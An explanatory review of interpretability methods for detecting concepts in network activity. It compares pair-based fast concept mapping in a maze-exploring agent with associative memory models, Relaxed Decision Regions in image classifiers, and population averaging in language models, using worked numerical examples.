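FCM works only if the network has already learned a suitable encoding, which Clay and colleagues say must be "unique and consistent". Consistent means that different doors activate largely the same pairs, and unique means that other things don't activate them. The abstract of the journal version, *Development of Few-Shot Learning Capabilities in Artificial Neural Networks When Learning* (2024), presents detection from as little as one labelled example as a sign of how good the maze network's encoding is.

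Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, similarly argue that people and networks can learn a concept from a few examples when the concept's examples occupy a small, well-bounded region in the space of possible activity. They use a different rule, which averages the activity on a few examples of each concept to get a prototype and assigns a new input to the nearest prototype. This rule always compares at least two concepts, so the examples of one serve as negatives for the other, whereas FCM compares the score with a fixed threshold and has no such contrast.

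Without negative examples, FCM can't identify useless pairs. If units 1 and 2 in the six-unit example also fired together on every picture of a wall, the detector would give each wall a score of at least 0.43 and report a door at both thresholds. Including one wall as a negative example would have exposed the problem. The review in Willshaw's thesis draws the same contrast between two early learning devices. The Adaline, which Widrow invented in 1960, lowers the weights of active inputs when it responds to a pattern of the wrong class and raises them when it fails to respond to one of the right class. The associative net, an ancestor of FCM, contains switches that learning can turn on but never off, just as FCM's counts can only go up.

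A unit's firing also cannot count as evidence against a concept in FCM. Suppose unit 3 fires only on pictures of open countryside. A linear probe could give it a negative weight, but FCM scores {1, 2, 3} the same as {1, 2}. Because extra activity can raise the score but never lower it, an input that activated every unit would match every concept perfectly. A frame with 29 active units, the maze network's maximum, has 406 active pairs, compared with 28 for a frame with eight active units, so it has many more chances to match a definition by accident.

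The threshold is also hard to set. Clay and colleagues note that raising it generally improves precision but lowers recall. With only positive examples, a researcher can measure recall but not precision. For example, the researcher can see that a threshold of 0.35 accepts all three example doors, but needs pictures of walls to learn how many walls it accepts.

### Counts that ignore how often each unit fires

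The abstract of the journal version describes FCM as using "correlated firing patterns", but the algorithm counts co-activation without correcting for how often each unit fires. Even if the maze network's most frequently firing unit were unrelated to doors, it would have about a one-in-four chance of firing on at least four of five door pictures.

Correcting for how often units fire together by chance can reverse the detector's decisions. Suppose that, over all frames, unit 1 in the six-unit example fires 60% of the time, unit 2 fires 50% and unit 4 fires 10%. If the units were independent, the pair 1–2 would be active on 30% of frames, 1–4 on 6% and 2–4 on 5%. On the door pictures, the three pairs were active 100%, 67% and 67% of the time, which is about 3, 11 and 13 times the chance rates. Scaling these ratios to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.12, 0.40 and 0.48, respectively. The input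 {1, 2, 3} now scores 0.12 and fails at both thresholds, while {2, 4, 5} scores 0.48 and passes at both.

This correction needs a sample of ordinary frames but no labels, and FCM already uses one to set each unit's firing threshold. The correction therefore partly makes up for the method's lack of negative examples. But like lift, it can overweight units that rarely fire.

Memory researchers have used a related correction. Sacramento and Wichert (2012), in *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory*, discuss a covariance rule, in which f is the average firing rate:

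wᵢⱼ ∝ Σ (xᵢ − f)(xⱼ − f).

They describe the same subtraction for scoring a new input. A stored pair then counts against a match if only one of its units fires, whereas in FCM such a pair adds nothing to the score. One value of f is enough in their models because all units fire equally often, but in the maze network each unit would need its own value. Sacramento and Wichert also let the number of active units vary from pattern to pattern. They found that a correction of this kind in the score compensated for the extra variation, although the memory became less efficient.

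### The link to associative memory

FCM's table of counts has the same form as the connections in some of the earliest models of memory. An associative memory stores patterns of activity and retrieves a whole pattern from part of it. In the associative net, which Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) introduced in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, input lines cross output lines, with a switch at each crossing. Storing an association turns on every switch where two active lines meet. If the inputs and outputs are the same units, the rule is

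wᵢⱼ = min(1, Σ xᵢ xⱼ),

which is a sum of outer products with every entry cut off at 1. As Löwe and Vermet (2026) explain in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, a related model by Amari keeps the full counts. FCM does the same until it discards all but the top N pairs.

In the six-unit example, the cut-off would give equal weight to all eight pairs that ever fired together, so {2, 4, 5} would score 2/8 and {1, 2, 3} would score 1/8. It would also discard the fact that units 1 and 2 fired on every door.

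Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, also summed outer products and set the diagonal to zero, but first replaced each 0 with −1. A pair's weight then rises by one when both units are active or both are silent, and falls by one when they differ. In the six-unit example, the pair 1–3 would have a weight of −3, because unit 1 fired on every door and unit 3 on none. A unit's silence would thus count as evidence, even without negative examples. However, in a layer where eight of 256 units fire on each input, about 94% of pairs are silent together, so most of the table would record shared silence. Hopfield linked the rule to Hebb's account of learning.

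Hopfield's network recalls a memory by updating its units repeatedly until the activity settles. FCM computes one score and stops, which makes it closer to models of familiarity, where the task is only to judge whether a pattern has occurred before. Sacramento and Wichert study one such model, which adds up the stored weights over all active pairs and applies a threshold, as FCM does. Judging familiarity is easier than recall. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units, none was stable, but how fast the units began to change still usually distinguished familiar patterns from unfamiliar ones.

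In all these memories, patterns that share units interfere with each other, which is called crosstalk. In Hopfield's simulations, recall became seriously unreliable once the number of patterns passed about 15% of the number of units. Similar patterns could also merge. With 100 units, two memories that differed in 30 places usually both survived, but two that differed in only 10 often fused into one.

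Crosstalk is weaker when few units fire, because two patterns then share fewer pairs. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (2015) reports that a standard Hopfield network of N units can store N/(2 log N) patterns, while one sparse design can store on the order of N²/(log N)². For 256 units, that is about 23 and 2,100 patterns, ignoring the unknown constant in the second formula. Löwe and Vermet show that storing triplets instead of pairs raises the capacity of some sparse memories from the order of (N/log N)² to (N/log N)³. This supports the idea that triplets are more specific, but the result is for random patterns in very large networks, so it does not show how well triplets would work for doors.

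Sparse memories still fill up, and rather suddenly. In the familiarity model of Sacramento and Wichert, a threshold that accepts every stored pattern also accepts a new random pattern with a probability of roughly

(1 − e^(−f²M))^(k(k−1)/2),

where M is the number of stored patterns, k is the number of active units in each and f is the share of units that k represents. The expression in the first brackets is the share of switches that are on. For 256 units with eight active, the formula gives about two false alarms in a million after 1,000 patterns, 1.4% after 2,000, 21% after 3,000 and 81% after 5,000.

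FCM avoids this kind of saturation by keeping a separate table for each concept. The examples in a table are supposed to overlap, so a pair that recurs across them is the best candidate for the concept's definition. An associative memory has to keep its patterns apart, and a pair that recurs in many of them makes them harder to distinguish.

Crosstalk returns when many concepts share the same units. Suppose unit 4 fires for doors and keys, unit 9 fires for doors and lamps, and the pair 4–9 is part of the definition of "door". A room with a key and a lamp but no door will still activate that pair. Two definitions can also share pairs. If half the weight of the "door" definition is on pairs that also belong to "window", then a window that activates all of its own pairs gives "door" a score of at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector would report a door at every such window. The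 researcher can find this overlap before running the detector by comparing the two lists of pairs. Raising the threshold or dropping the shared pairs would reduce these false reports, but either change may cause the detector to miss some real doors.

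## How well pair-based detection worked in a simulated maze

Clay and colleagues tested FCM on pictures from Obstacle Tower, a computer game in which a player climbs a tower floor by floor, going through doors and solving puzzles. *Obstacle Tower* (2019) presented the game as a challenge for AI agents, which did far worse at it than people at the time. The floors come in five visual styles, so the same kind of door can look quite different from one floor to another, and a definition built from a few doors has to work despite these differences.

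### Four networks with 256 units each

The FCM experiment grew out of an earlier study, *Learning sparse and meaningful representations through embodiment* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent on very rare rewards and found that it formed stable patterns of activity for doors without any labels. In the FCM experiment, the agent learned through curiosity instead. A curious agent is rewarded for finding observations that its model of the world handles badly. Once the model has learned a room, that room yields little reward, so the agent moves on.

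*Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence* (2021) applied the same principle with a separate network that learned to represent pictures. The agent was rewarded for that network's error, so it looked for pictures the network couldn't yet represent well. Random noise is a problem for this approach because the network's error on it stays high however long it trains. In the maze experiment, the units of interest belong to the agent itself.

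Clay and colleagues compared the agent with three other networks and used a layer of 256 units in each:

| Network | What it learned to do | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Explore the maze | None |
| Autoencoder | Compress and rebuild pictures | None |
| Classifier | Name the objects in pictures | Millions |
| Random control | Nothing (its weights stay random) | None |

*Data from Neural Network Training in the Obstacle Tower Environment* (Clay, 2020) describes where the pictures used to train the earlier study's autoencoder and classifier came from. The trained agent collected them, a program labelled them, and someone cross-checked the labels by hand. When networks learn from much the same pictures, differences between them are more likely to come from their tasks. An autoencoder has to keep whatever helps rebuild the picture, including wall texture, whereas an agent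 can ignore anything irrelevant to its next move.

### Five examples and 500 test pictures

The test covered six concepts, including "key", "key door" and other types of door. For each concept, Clay and colleagues drew five labelled pictures at random, stored the ten pairs of units that fired together most often on them, and counted the concept as present in any new picture whose evidence score was above 20%. They checked the detector on 250 pictures that contained the concept and 250 that didn't, and ran the procedure 100 times. Because the result depends on which five pictures are drawn, the average over 100 runs describes how the method does with typical examples, and a single use may do better or worse.

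With equal numbers of positive and negative pictures, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the detector rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and so does a detector that never reports anything. An accuracy of 75% could mean that the detector finds every door but also reports one in half of the pictures without doors, or that it misses half the doors but never reports one that isn't there. Precision is also higher on balanced sets than it would be if the concept were rarer.

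A threshold of 20% is lenient. If the ten pairs have equal weight, three active pairs are enough to exceed it, and three units firing together can supply all three. How much this matters depends on how often the units fire. Suppose the ten pairs connect five units that fire independently. If each unit fires on 3% of pictures, the average in the agent's layer, at least three fire together on about 1 picture in 4,000. If each fires on 30%, this happens on 16% of pictures. A low threshold therefore suits the agent's layer, where about 8 of 256 units are active in an average frame. However, the busiest unit was active on 54.71% of frames.

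The effect of the threshold depends on the number of pairs, N. Raising N while leaving the threshold at 20% makes the detector stricter in one respect, much as raising the threshold does. With 100 equally weighted pairs, 21 have to be active, which takes at least seven units, nearly as many as are active in an average frame. But the extra pairs fired together on fewer of the examples, so they are less reliable evidence. With a single pair, the score is either 0 or 1, so the threshold no longer matters.

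Each definition used five labelled pictures, but Clay and colleagues used many more to choose N and the threshold, so "five examples" doesn't cover all the labels the detector needed. The extra labels may have made little difference. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, faced the same objection about an image classifier with two settings, which they had chosen on large validation sets. When they chose the settings again with only as many validation pictures per class as training examples, no average accuracy changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. The same check on FCM would show how much its results depend on the extra labels.

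### The agent compared with the other networks

In *Development of Few-Shot Learning Capabilities in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the journal version, Clay and colleagues conclude that what a network learns through interaction works better for few-shot learning (learning to recognise something from a handful of examples) than what non-interactive methods learn. The preprint shows the accuracies for each concept and network only in charts, so it's hard to judge how large the differences are.

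It's also hard to tell how much of the agent's advantage comes from exploration. The autoencoder and the classifier had much denser activity, and the calculation above shows that a lenient threshold can work very badly on a dense layer. The agent may therefore do better under FCM partly because its activity is sparse. A linear probe on each layer would help to settle this, since it doesn't need sparse activity.

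The classifier is a useful case because it has a trained read-out, the output layer that turns hidden activity into an object's name. The read-out gets its information about the picture through the hidden units, so anything the classifier can name must be present in those units in some form. If FCM fails to find a concept there, the concept may still be present in a form that pairs of firing units don't capture.

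Training that read-out took 7.9 million labels according to the text of Clay and colleagues' preprint, or six million according to a caption. Pair-based detection needs 30 labels, five for each of six concepts, so even the lower figure is 200,000 times as many. This difference is the strongest practical argument for the method, but the ratio overstates the reduction in labeling work. The agent had to explore for a long time before 30 labels could be of any use, and a program can easily label pictures from a simulated world.

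### One example, and other ways to use the examples

Clay and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1 to 50, and found that one could be enough to identify an object. This is surprising because a single picture gives no basis for ranking the pairs. If eight units are active, all 28 pairs tie, so keeping ten means dropping 18 arbitrarily. The definition can still work if most of the units that fire in front of a door are responding to the door. A second example begins to separate the pairs that respond to the door from those that respond to the wall behind it.

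They then compared FCM with a support vector machine and with versions of FCM that used single units or triplets. These results are also shown in charts, with no numbers given in the text. The comparison with single units is the most relevant to whether joint firing adds anything.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that pairs are essential. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, report that the prototype rule of Sorscher and colleagues does at least as well with few examples as several common methods, including support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The rule uses every unit's activation but no pairs. Li and colleagues worked with larger networks trained on labelled photographs and didn't test FCM, so pairs might still help in a small layer with sparse activity. Anyone proposing a pair-based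 detector should still compare it with this rule, which is about as easy to compute.

### Why keys were hard to detect

FCM couldn't extract "key" and "key door" well, probably because the agent had little experience of either. According to *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), puzzles with keys and locked doors begin on level 5 of the game. In the paper that introduced the game, level 5 was the highest level reached by a simple network trained with PPO, the standard algorithm that Clay used for the earlier maze agent. An agent that seldom gets that far gets little training that would develop units for distinguishing a key from other small objects, or a locked door from an ordinary one.

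This explanation fits FCM's dependence on what the network has already learned. Training an agent that starts on higher floors would test the explanation directly. An easier test would be to train a linear probe on the same 256 units with thousands of labelled keys. If the probe also failed, the layer would probably lack the information, or at least not hold it in a simple form. If the probe succeeded, the problem would be the pairs or having only five examples.

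The same dependence on experience limits the other results. All come from one game, where doors of the same type are copies of a few computer models, so five examples cover far more of the possible doors than they would in photographs of real buildings. The layer is also small; in a layer of 4,096 units with the same 3% active, each picture would activate about 7,500 pairs, and FCM would have to choose its ten from many that tied by chance. The experiment is best treated as an early demonstration that pairs of firing units can represent a concept in a small network with sparse activity.

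### Later work on learning from few examples

Researchers have since obtained good few-shot recognition from networks that did not explore an environment. In *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) trained an image network with SimCLR, which needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to respond similarly to the two copies and differently to other pictures. They also trained a second network of nearly the same design using labels.

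Both networks were trained on only half of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs. Kataoka and colleagues divided the categories by family, so a network trained on wolves couldn't be tested on lions. For every pair of the 50 new categories, they took ten examples from each category and applied the prototype rule. In its best layer, the network trained without labels reached about 89% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the network trained with labels. The label-free network's accuracy was also fairly stable across layers, while the other network was more accurate in its deeper layers. A third network, trained with a related label-free method called SimSiam, was less accurate, so accuracy also depends on which label-free method is used.

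These results weaken the case that interaction makes few-shot learning possible. The preprint's comparison included no network trained like SimCLR, only an autoencoder, which may be a weak baseline. But the agent can't be ranked against SimCLR, because the two tests differ. In the test that gave the 89% and 90%, the networks classified each picture into one of two categories, whereas FCM must detect whether a concept is present at all, without any examples of its absence.

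Li and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why so few examples can be enough for the prototype rule. In the simplest case, two concepts vary by the same amount, and none of that variation runs along the line between their centres. The error rate with m examples of each is then

error = H(½ d² √(Dm)),

where d is the distance between the two centres divided by the typical distance of an example from its own centre, D is roughly the number of directions in which the examples vary, and H(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. If d² is 0.2 and D is 50, the error is 24% with one example, 5.7% with five and 1.3% with ten.

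A larger D reduces the error because, when examples vary in many directions, the peculiarities of any one example are unlikely to point towards the other concept. Real concepts also vary somewhat along the line between the centres, which leaves some error that no number of examples can remove. The formula applies only to the prototype rule, not to FCM. Li and colleagues also found that few-shot learning worked poorly in an untrained network, so the rule can't make up for a poor encoding.

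More recently, Bensaid and colleagues tested how well classifiers work with only a few labels. They took DINOv3, a large image network trained without labels, left it unchanged, and trained a linear probe on its output for 11 image datasets, one of which has 1,000 classes. Average accuracy was 62.0% with one example per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with 16. These tasks are much harder than choosing between two categories, so the figures aren't comparable with those from CIFAR-100. Classifiers trained on one example per class were still weak, even though DINOv3 is a far better network than the maze agent's.

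Bensaid and colleagues compared a simple probe that also used the class names with several more elaborate methods, all on the same features from a network trained on both pictures and text. None of the elaborate methods did materially better. Most of the improvement over earlier work came from better features. If the same holds for FCM, a researcher with a poor "key" detector would gain little by adjusting N. But someone who wants to understand a particular network can't replace it with a better one, and can only choose which layer and which of its units to use.

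## Selecting the units whose state stays the same across examples

Fast concept mapping stores only pairs of units that often fire together, so a unit that is reliably silent when the network is shown a door can't contribute to the definition of "door". Two later methods look at units one at a time and keep those whose state, firing or silent, hardly changes across examples. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) introduced the Relaxed Decision Region (RDR) for image classifiers. RDR gathers its own examples and needs no labels. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used population averaging, mainly on language models. Population averaging needs labels but doesn't binarise the activations.

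### Pictures with similar on-off patterns

Chang and colleagues work with ReLU networks and binarise the activations at zero, so a unit's state is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. The list of states of a chosen set of units is the input's configuration. The Hamming distance between two configurations is the number of units whose states differ, so a unit that is 0 on both inputs counts as a match, just like a unit that is 1 on both. For example, if five units have the configuration (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) on one picture and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) on another, the distance is 2.

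The on-off states of the units in a ReLU network determine which calculation the network carries out. ReLU either keeps a unit's sum or replaces it with zero, so for any one combination of states in the layers above a given layer, the rest of the network reduces to a single linear formula. Chang and colleagues call the set of inputs that share this formula a decision region. Such regions are too small to stand for concepts. Even the training picture closest to one photograph of a stage differed from it in the states of more than 2,700 units. Inputs in an RDR need to match in only a few selected units.

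The method starts from a single target picture instead of a named concept. It uses the k training pictures with the smallest Hamming distance from the target, including the target itself, as positives and the rest as negatives. It ignores class labels, so the positives for a picture labelled "stage" can include one labelled "oboe" if both pictures show people performing.

Which pictures count as nearest depends on the measure of distance. For the photograph of a stage, the four nearest pictures by Hamming distance showed people in stage-like places. The nearest four by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of activations, included a spider web and a dishrag. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two lists, gave better results, but they included a prayer rug that ranked 376th by Hamming distance. One likely reason is that doubling every activation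 changes neither the configuration nor the direction but moves the picture a long way in Euclidean distance, so a picture with strong contrast could end up far from a fainter picture of the same thing.

### Choosing the units

Given the positives and negatives, Chang and colleagues look for t units and a required state for each. They minimise

E[d(x, p)] − E[d(y, p)],

where x is a random positive, y is a random negative, p is the list of required states and d is the Hamming distance over the t units. The first term is small when the positives match the required states, and the second is large when the negatives don't.

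Hamming distance is a sum over units, so each unit can be scored separately. Suppose a unit fires on a share a of the positives and a share b of the negatives. Requiring it to fire contributes (1 − a) − (1 − b) = b − a to the objective, and requiring it to be silent contributes a − b. The better choice contributes −|a − b|. The best t units are therefore those with the largest difference between the two firing rates, and a greedy algorithm, which picks one unit at a time without revising earlier picks, finds the exact optimum. Chang and colleagues also require each candidate unit to have the same state on every positive, which guarantees that all the positives fall inside the region.

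Here are made-up firing rates for five units, with five positives and t = 2:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate on positives | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Firing rate on negatives | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Same state on all positives | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Unit 5 has the second-largest difference but was silent on one positive, so it isn't a candidate. The algorithm picks unit 1, which has to fire, and unit 3, which has to be silent. A new picture belongs to the region only if it meets both conditions. If the two units were independent on the negatives, 3% of the negatives (0.10 × 0.30) would fall in the region.

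FCM with three pairs would store 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4, each of which is active on all five positives. Two-thirds of the weight would then be on pairs that include unit 2, which fires on 90% of the other pictures. FCM would also miss unit 3. RDR avoids both problems because it compares the positives with negatives and treats silence as a state. It also takes less computation, because it needs only two firing rates per unit, whereas a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs.

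Because RDR judges units separately, it can't detect when two of them are redundant. Suppose unit 3 happens to be silent on every negative on which unit 1 fires. Requiring unit 3 to be silent then excludes nothing more, and 10% of the negatives still match. Unit 4 would be the better partner if it never fired together with unit 1 on a negative, because requiring both to fire would then exclude all the negatives. RDR would need information about pairs of units to find this out. Its greedy choice minimises the objective, which concerns the average number of mismatches, but doesn't necessarily minimise the number of false matches.

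FCM also has an advantage when a concept comes in two forms. As in the earlier example, it can store one pair of units for nearby doors and another for distant doors, but none of the four units has the same state on all doors. RDR would usually avoid this problem by gathering only nearby doors around a nearby target, but the researcher would then have to recognise two regions as one concept.

### The number of neighbours and the number of units

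Chang and colleagues found that k from 5 to 10 and t from 9 to 15 worked well in the second-to-last convolutional block of their networks. Raising t adds conditions, so the region becomes smaller and more specific. Raising k has the opposite effect, because a unit's state has to stay the same across more, and more varied, pictures. Raising k from 5 to 10 might broaden the shared concept from "brown dog standing on grass" to "animal with legs".

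The evidence score of an RDR is the share of the t units that are in their required state. The region includes only inputs with a perfect score, which is strict for a detector. If each of ten units independently has the required state on 95% of new pictures that show the concept, all ten match on only 60% of these pictures. Allowing one mismatch would raise this to 91%, but it would also raise the probability of accepting an unrelated picture from 0.1% to 1.1%, if each unit independently has an even chance of matching on that picture.

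RDR will nearly always find units whose state is the same across the positives, because it chose the positives for their similar configurations. Some of this agreement may be due to chance. A unit that fires at random on half of all pictures has the same state on all five positives about 6% of the time, so a layer of 100,000 such units would yield about 6,250 candidates. The greedy rule reduces this problem, because these units have a difference of only 0.5 and rank below more distinctive ones. A unit that fires at random on 10% of pictures could reach a difference of 0.9 only by firing on all five positives, which has a probability of one in 100,000. Even agreement that isn't due to chance doesn't guarantee that the pictures share something a person could name.

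### Legs, breeds and wrong answers

To see what the pictures in a region had in common, Chang and colleagues looked at which parts of each picture activated the selected units. In layer 12 of the image classifier VGG19, with k = 8 and t = 10, one region contained several breeds of dog and a picture from the class "parallel bars". The activity was concentrated on the legs of both dogs and people. Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the parts of a picture that influence the predicted class, didn't pick out the legs in this layer, but this isn't a serious failing because legs don't distinguish the dog classes from "parallel bars". In another test, with k = 10 and t = 15, they used Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have labelled objects and parts pixel by pixel. The pictures in a region shared labels that fitted the concept it seemed to capture. Regions captured shapes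 in the lower layers of VGG19 and features of particular classes in the higher ones.

These are selected examples, and a person looking at eight similar pictures can usually find something they share. The test on breeds is more objective. Chang and colleagues trained three networks only to distinguish cats from dogs, then built regions around 50 random target pictures from the Oxford-pet dataset, which has 37 breeds. They measured purity, the share of a region's pictures that show the same breed as the target. Picking pictures at random would give a purity of about 3%, or 4–8% if they all came from the right species.

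| How the group was formed | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDR | 35.1% | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| Nearest neighbours by Hamming distance, all units | 30.3% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Linear direction fitted to the Hamming neighbours | 31.4% | 38.7% | 32.3% |
| RDR with neighbours by cosine distance | 30.9% | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| RDR with neighbours by Euclidean distance | 24.1% | 25.2% | 30.3% |

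The networks had therefore learned a good deal about breeds without being trained to. Still, about three in five pictures in a typical region were of some other breed, so an RDR would make a poor breed detector.

The table also helps separate the effects of the method's two steps. Selecting a few units raised purity by 2 to 8 percentage points over taking the nearest neighbours across all units. Gathering the neighbours by Hamming instead of Euclidean distance raised it by 4 to 16 points, so more of the benefit came from comparing on-off states than from choosing the right units. A linear direction fitted to the same neighbours, which works much like a linear probe, came within 4 points of RDR on every network. With only 50 targets per network, gaps of 2 points may be luck. Purity also disagreed with entropy, a measure of how mixed the breeds in a group are, on MobileNetV2, where the plain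 nearest neighbours were slightly less mixed than the RDRs (1.498 against 1.531). Selecting units is therefore justified more by interpretability than by accuracy, since a researcher can inspect ten units but not a distance computed over thousands.

Explaining a wrong answer requires different negatives. When a network had called a French bulldog a Saluki, a tall and slender breed, Chang and colleagues used correctly labelled French bulldogs as the negatives, so the selected units had to distinguish the misclassified picture and its neighbours from ordinary bulldogs. The activity of these units pointed to long legs, which are common in pictures of Salukis. The researchers also compared such explanations with people's notes on errors in ImageNet-X, a set of annotated photographs. In one case, a network had mistaken a reel for a carousel, and the note mentioned a child holding the reel. The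 evidence consists of individual cases like these, which suggest what may have misled the network. Showing that long legs caused the error would require changing the legs or the units and seeing whether the network's answer changed.

### Averaging the activity of a population

On-off states are less informative when a unit's activation varies around zero, as it does in the residual stream of a language model. Wu and colleagues call a recurring pattern of activity a "chunk", after the psychological idea that people group things that occur together into larger wholes. Population averaging looks for the chunk that belongs to a labelled concept, such as the word "cheese". Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, the first version of the paper, set out the steps:

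1. Record the activations h at every occurrence of "cheese" in a training text, and average them to get a mean mᵢ for each unit i.
2. Keep unit i if |hᵢ − mᵢ| ≤ tol at every occurrence, where tol is a tolerance. Call the set of these units C.
3. For each occurrence, compute the distance from the mean over the selected units, Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)² / d, where d is the number of units in the whole layer.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the radius, Δ.

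The detector counts a new input as "cheese" if its distance from the average activity is no larger than Δ, which means that it falls inside a ball of radius Δ around that average.

Suppose a layer has four units and the training text contains "cheese" three times:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second occurrence | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
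| Third occurrence | 1.1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the method keeps units 1, 2 and 4. The first occurrence is the farthest from the mean, at (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.0075, so this is the radius. A new input with activations (1.15, −0.45, 5.0, 0.05) has a distance of 0.0019 and counts as "cheese", regardless of the value of unit 3. An input with activations (1.3, −0.5, 0.4, 0) has a distance of 0.01, so the detector rejects it only because unit 1 is slightly more active than on any of the examples. FCM would not reject an input for this reason.

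The tolerance matters. If it were 2, the method would keep all four units, and the wide variation in unit 3 would increase the radius to 0.645. The input (0, 0, 0.4, 0) would then count as "cheese" because its distance, 0.365, would be within that radius, even though its values in units 1 and 2 are very different from those of the examples.

Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances, starting at 2 and reducing the value by 20% each time to about 0.0003. They keep the one that best combines high recall with a low false positive rate on the training data. The radius is set to include every training occurrence of the concept, so recall is always 100% and the choice depends only on false positives. Population averaging therefore needs negative examples to choose the tolerance, even though the mean, the set of units and the radius are computed from positives. When the concept is a word in a text, getting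 negatives requires no extra work because every other word is one.

The negatives affect only the tolerance, not which units are selected. Unit 4 in the example stays near zero on every occurrence of "cheese", but it may stay near zero on all other words too. RDR would discard such a unit because its firing rate would be about the same on positives and negatives, but population averaging keeps it. A few of these units do little harm, but if they made up most of a definition, almost anything would match it.

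Requiring consistency at every occurrence also makes the rule stricter as examples accumulate. A unit that stays within the tolerance on 99% of occurrences has a 37% chance of staying within it on all of 100, and almost no chance on all of 1,000. A single mislabelled example can both remove good units and enlarge the radius. Dropping the largest few percent of deviations would make the definition less fragile. The average can also be unrepresentative if a word has several distinct states, because it may lie between them and resemble none.

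### Words in language models

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 units per layer in the residual stream. They defined "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" by the activity on the last token of each word. In every layer, the detectors found most occurrences of these words in new text with few false positives and distinguished the words from one another. According to Wu and colleagues, detection was more accurate in the earlier layers, probably because later layers do additional processing that depends on context.

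Recognising "cheese" in an early layer is little harder than searching the text for the word. A language model begins by looking up the same list of numbers every time a token occurs, and the first layers change this list only gradually. The results for later layers are stronger evidence of a stable concept, since by then the activity also reflects the rest of the sentence and the model's prediction of the next token.

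To test the method more widely, the researchers applied it to the 100 most frequent English words and to three more models with quite different designs. T5 has one part for reading text and another for writing it. RWKV processes one token at a time and keeps a running memory, and Mamba does something similar with different mathematics. Population averaging reliably detected the words in all three, so it doesn't depend on the design of Llama. However, these words are mostly ones like "the" and "of", which are hardly concepts in the way "door" is.

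Wu and colleagues also built definitions from activity up to two tokens after a word, to test whether the model retains it, and up to two tokens before, to test whether the model predicts it. These tests are harder to pass by recognising the current token, because that token is not the word being detected. Both kinds of detection worked, but the pattern of activity for a word differed depending on whether the model was processing, retaining or predicting it. A detector for "cheese" as the current token would therefore be unsuitable for finding out whether the model is about to write "cheese". In the first version of the paper, fewer units had a consistent state before a word than on it or after it.

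### Is the comparison with SAE latents fair?

Wu and colleagues report that the chunks they found by population averaging predicted the selected words better than the best individual latents from an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama 3. For each concept, they took the latents that were most active on it, set a threshold for each latent on the training data, and tested them on new text.

The comparison is useful to someone who has a ready-made SAE and wants to know whether one of its latents would work as a detector. It favors raw units over SAE latents, because population averaging can use up to 4,096 activations and a single latent supplies only one. An SAE may also split "cheese" across several latents, such as one for recipes and another for shopping, and each would miss the occurrences the other covers. And the most active latent isn't always the most distinctive, since a latent for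 food in general could be very active on both "cheese" and "bread".

A fairer test would compare a group of raw units with a group of SAE latents. The researcher could apply population averaging to the latents, or train a linear probe on the latents and another on the raw units with the same labels. Single latents may also be easy to beat. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on rap lyrics about interpretability, mentions a result that SAEs do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for language models. Wu and colleagues' result is good evidence that a group of units can do better than one latent, but it doesn't establish that raw units are a better basis for the group than latents.

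### A story pattern as a concept

A concept can also be a pattern of events in a story. Wu and colleagues wrote short stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. In one, the narrator goes to a coffee shop, orders a latte, takes a sip and loves it. Control stories broke the pattern, for example by having the narrator reheat leftovers and eat them on the couch. The researchers selected the units using activity on the token that ends each sentence in 20 stories with the pattern and 13 controls. They then tested the group on 18 new stories with the pattern and 15 new controls. The group was active at the ends of sentences in the stories with the pattern but not in the controls.

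This test avoids the objection about early layers, because every sentence ends with much the same token and the information has to come from the words before it. It is less clear whether the detector responds to the order of events. The control stories lack both the pattern and a purchase, so a detector for "buying food" could separate the two sets without responding to order. Stories with the same events in the wrong order would be a better control. The sample is also small. If a detector classified 30 of the 33 test stories correctly, or 91%, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 76% and 97%.

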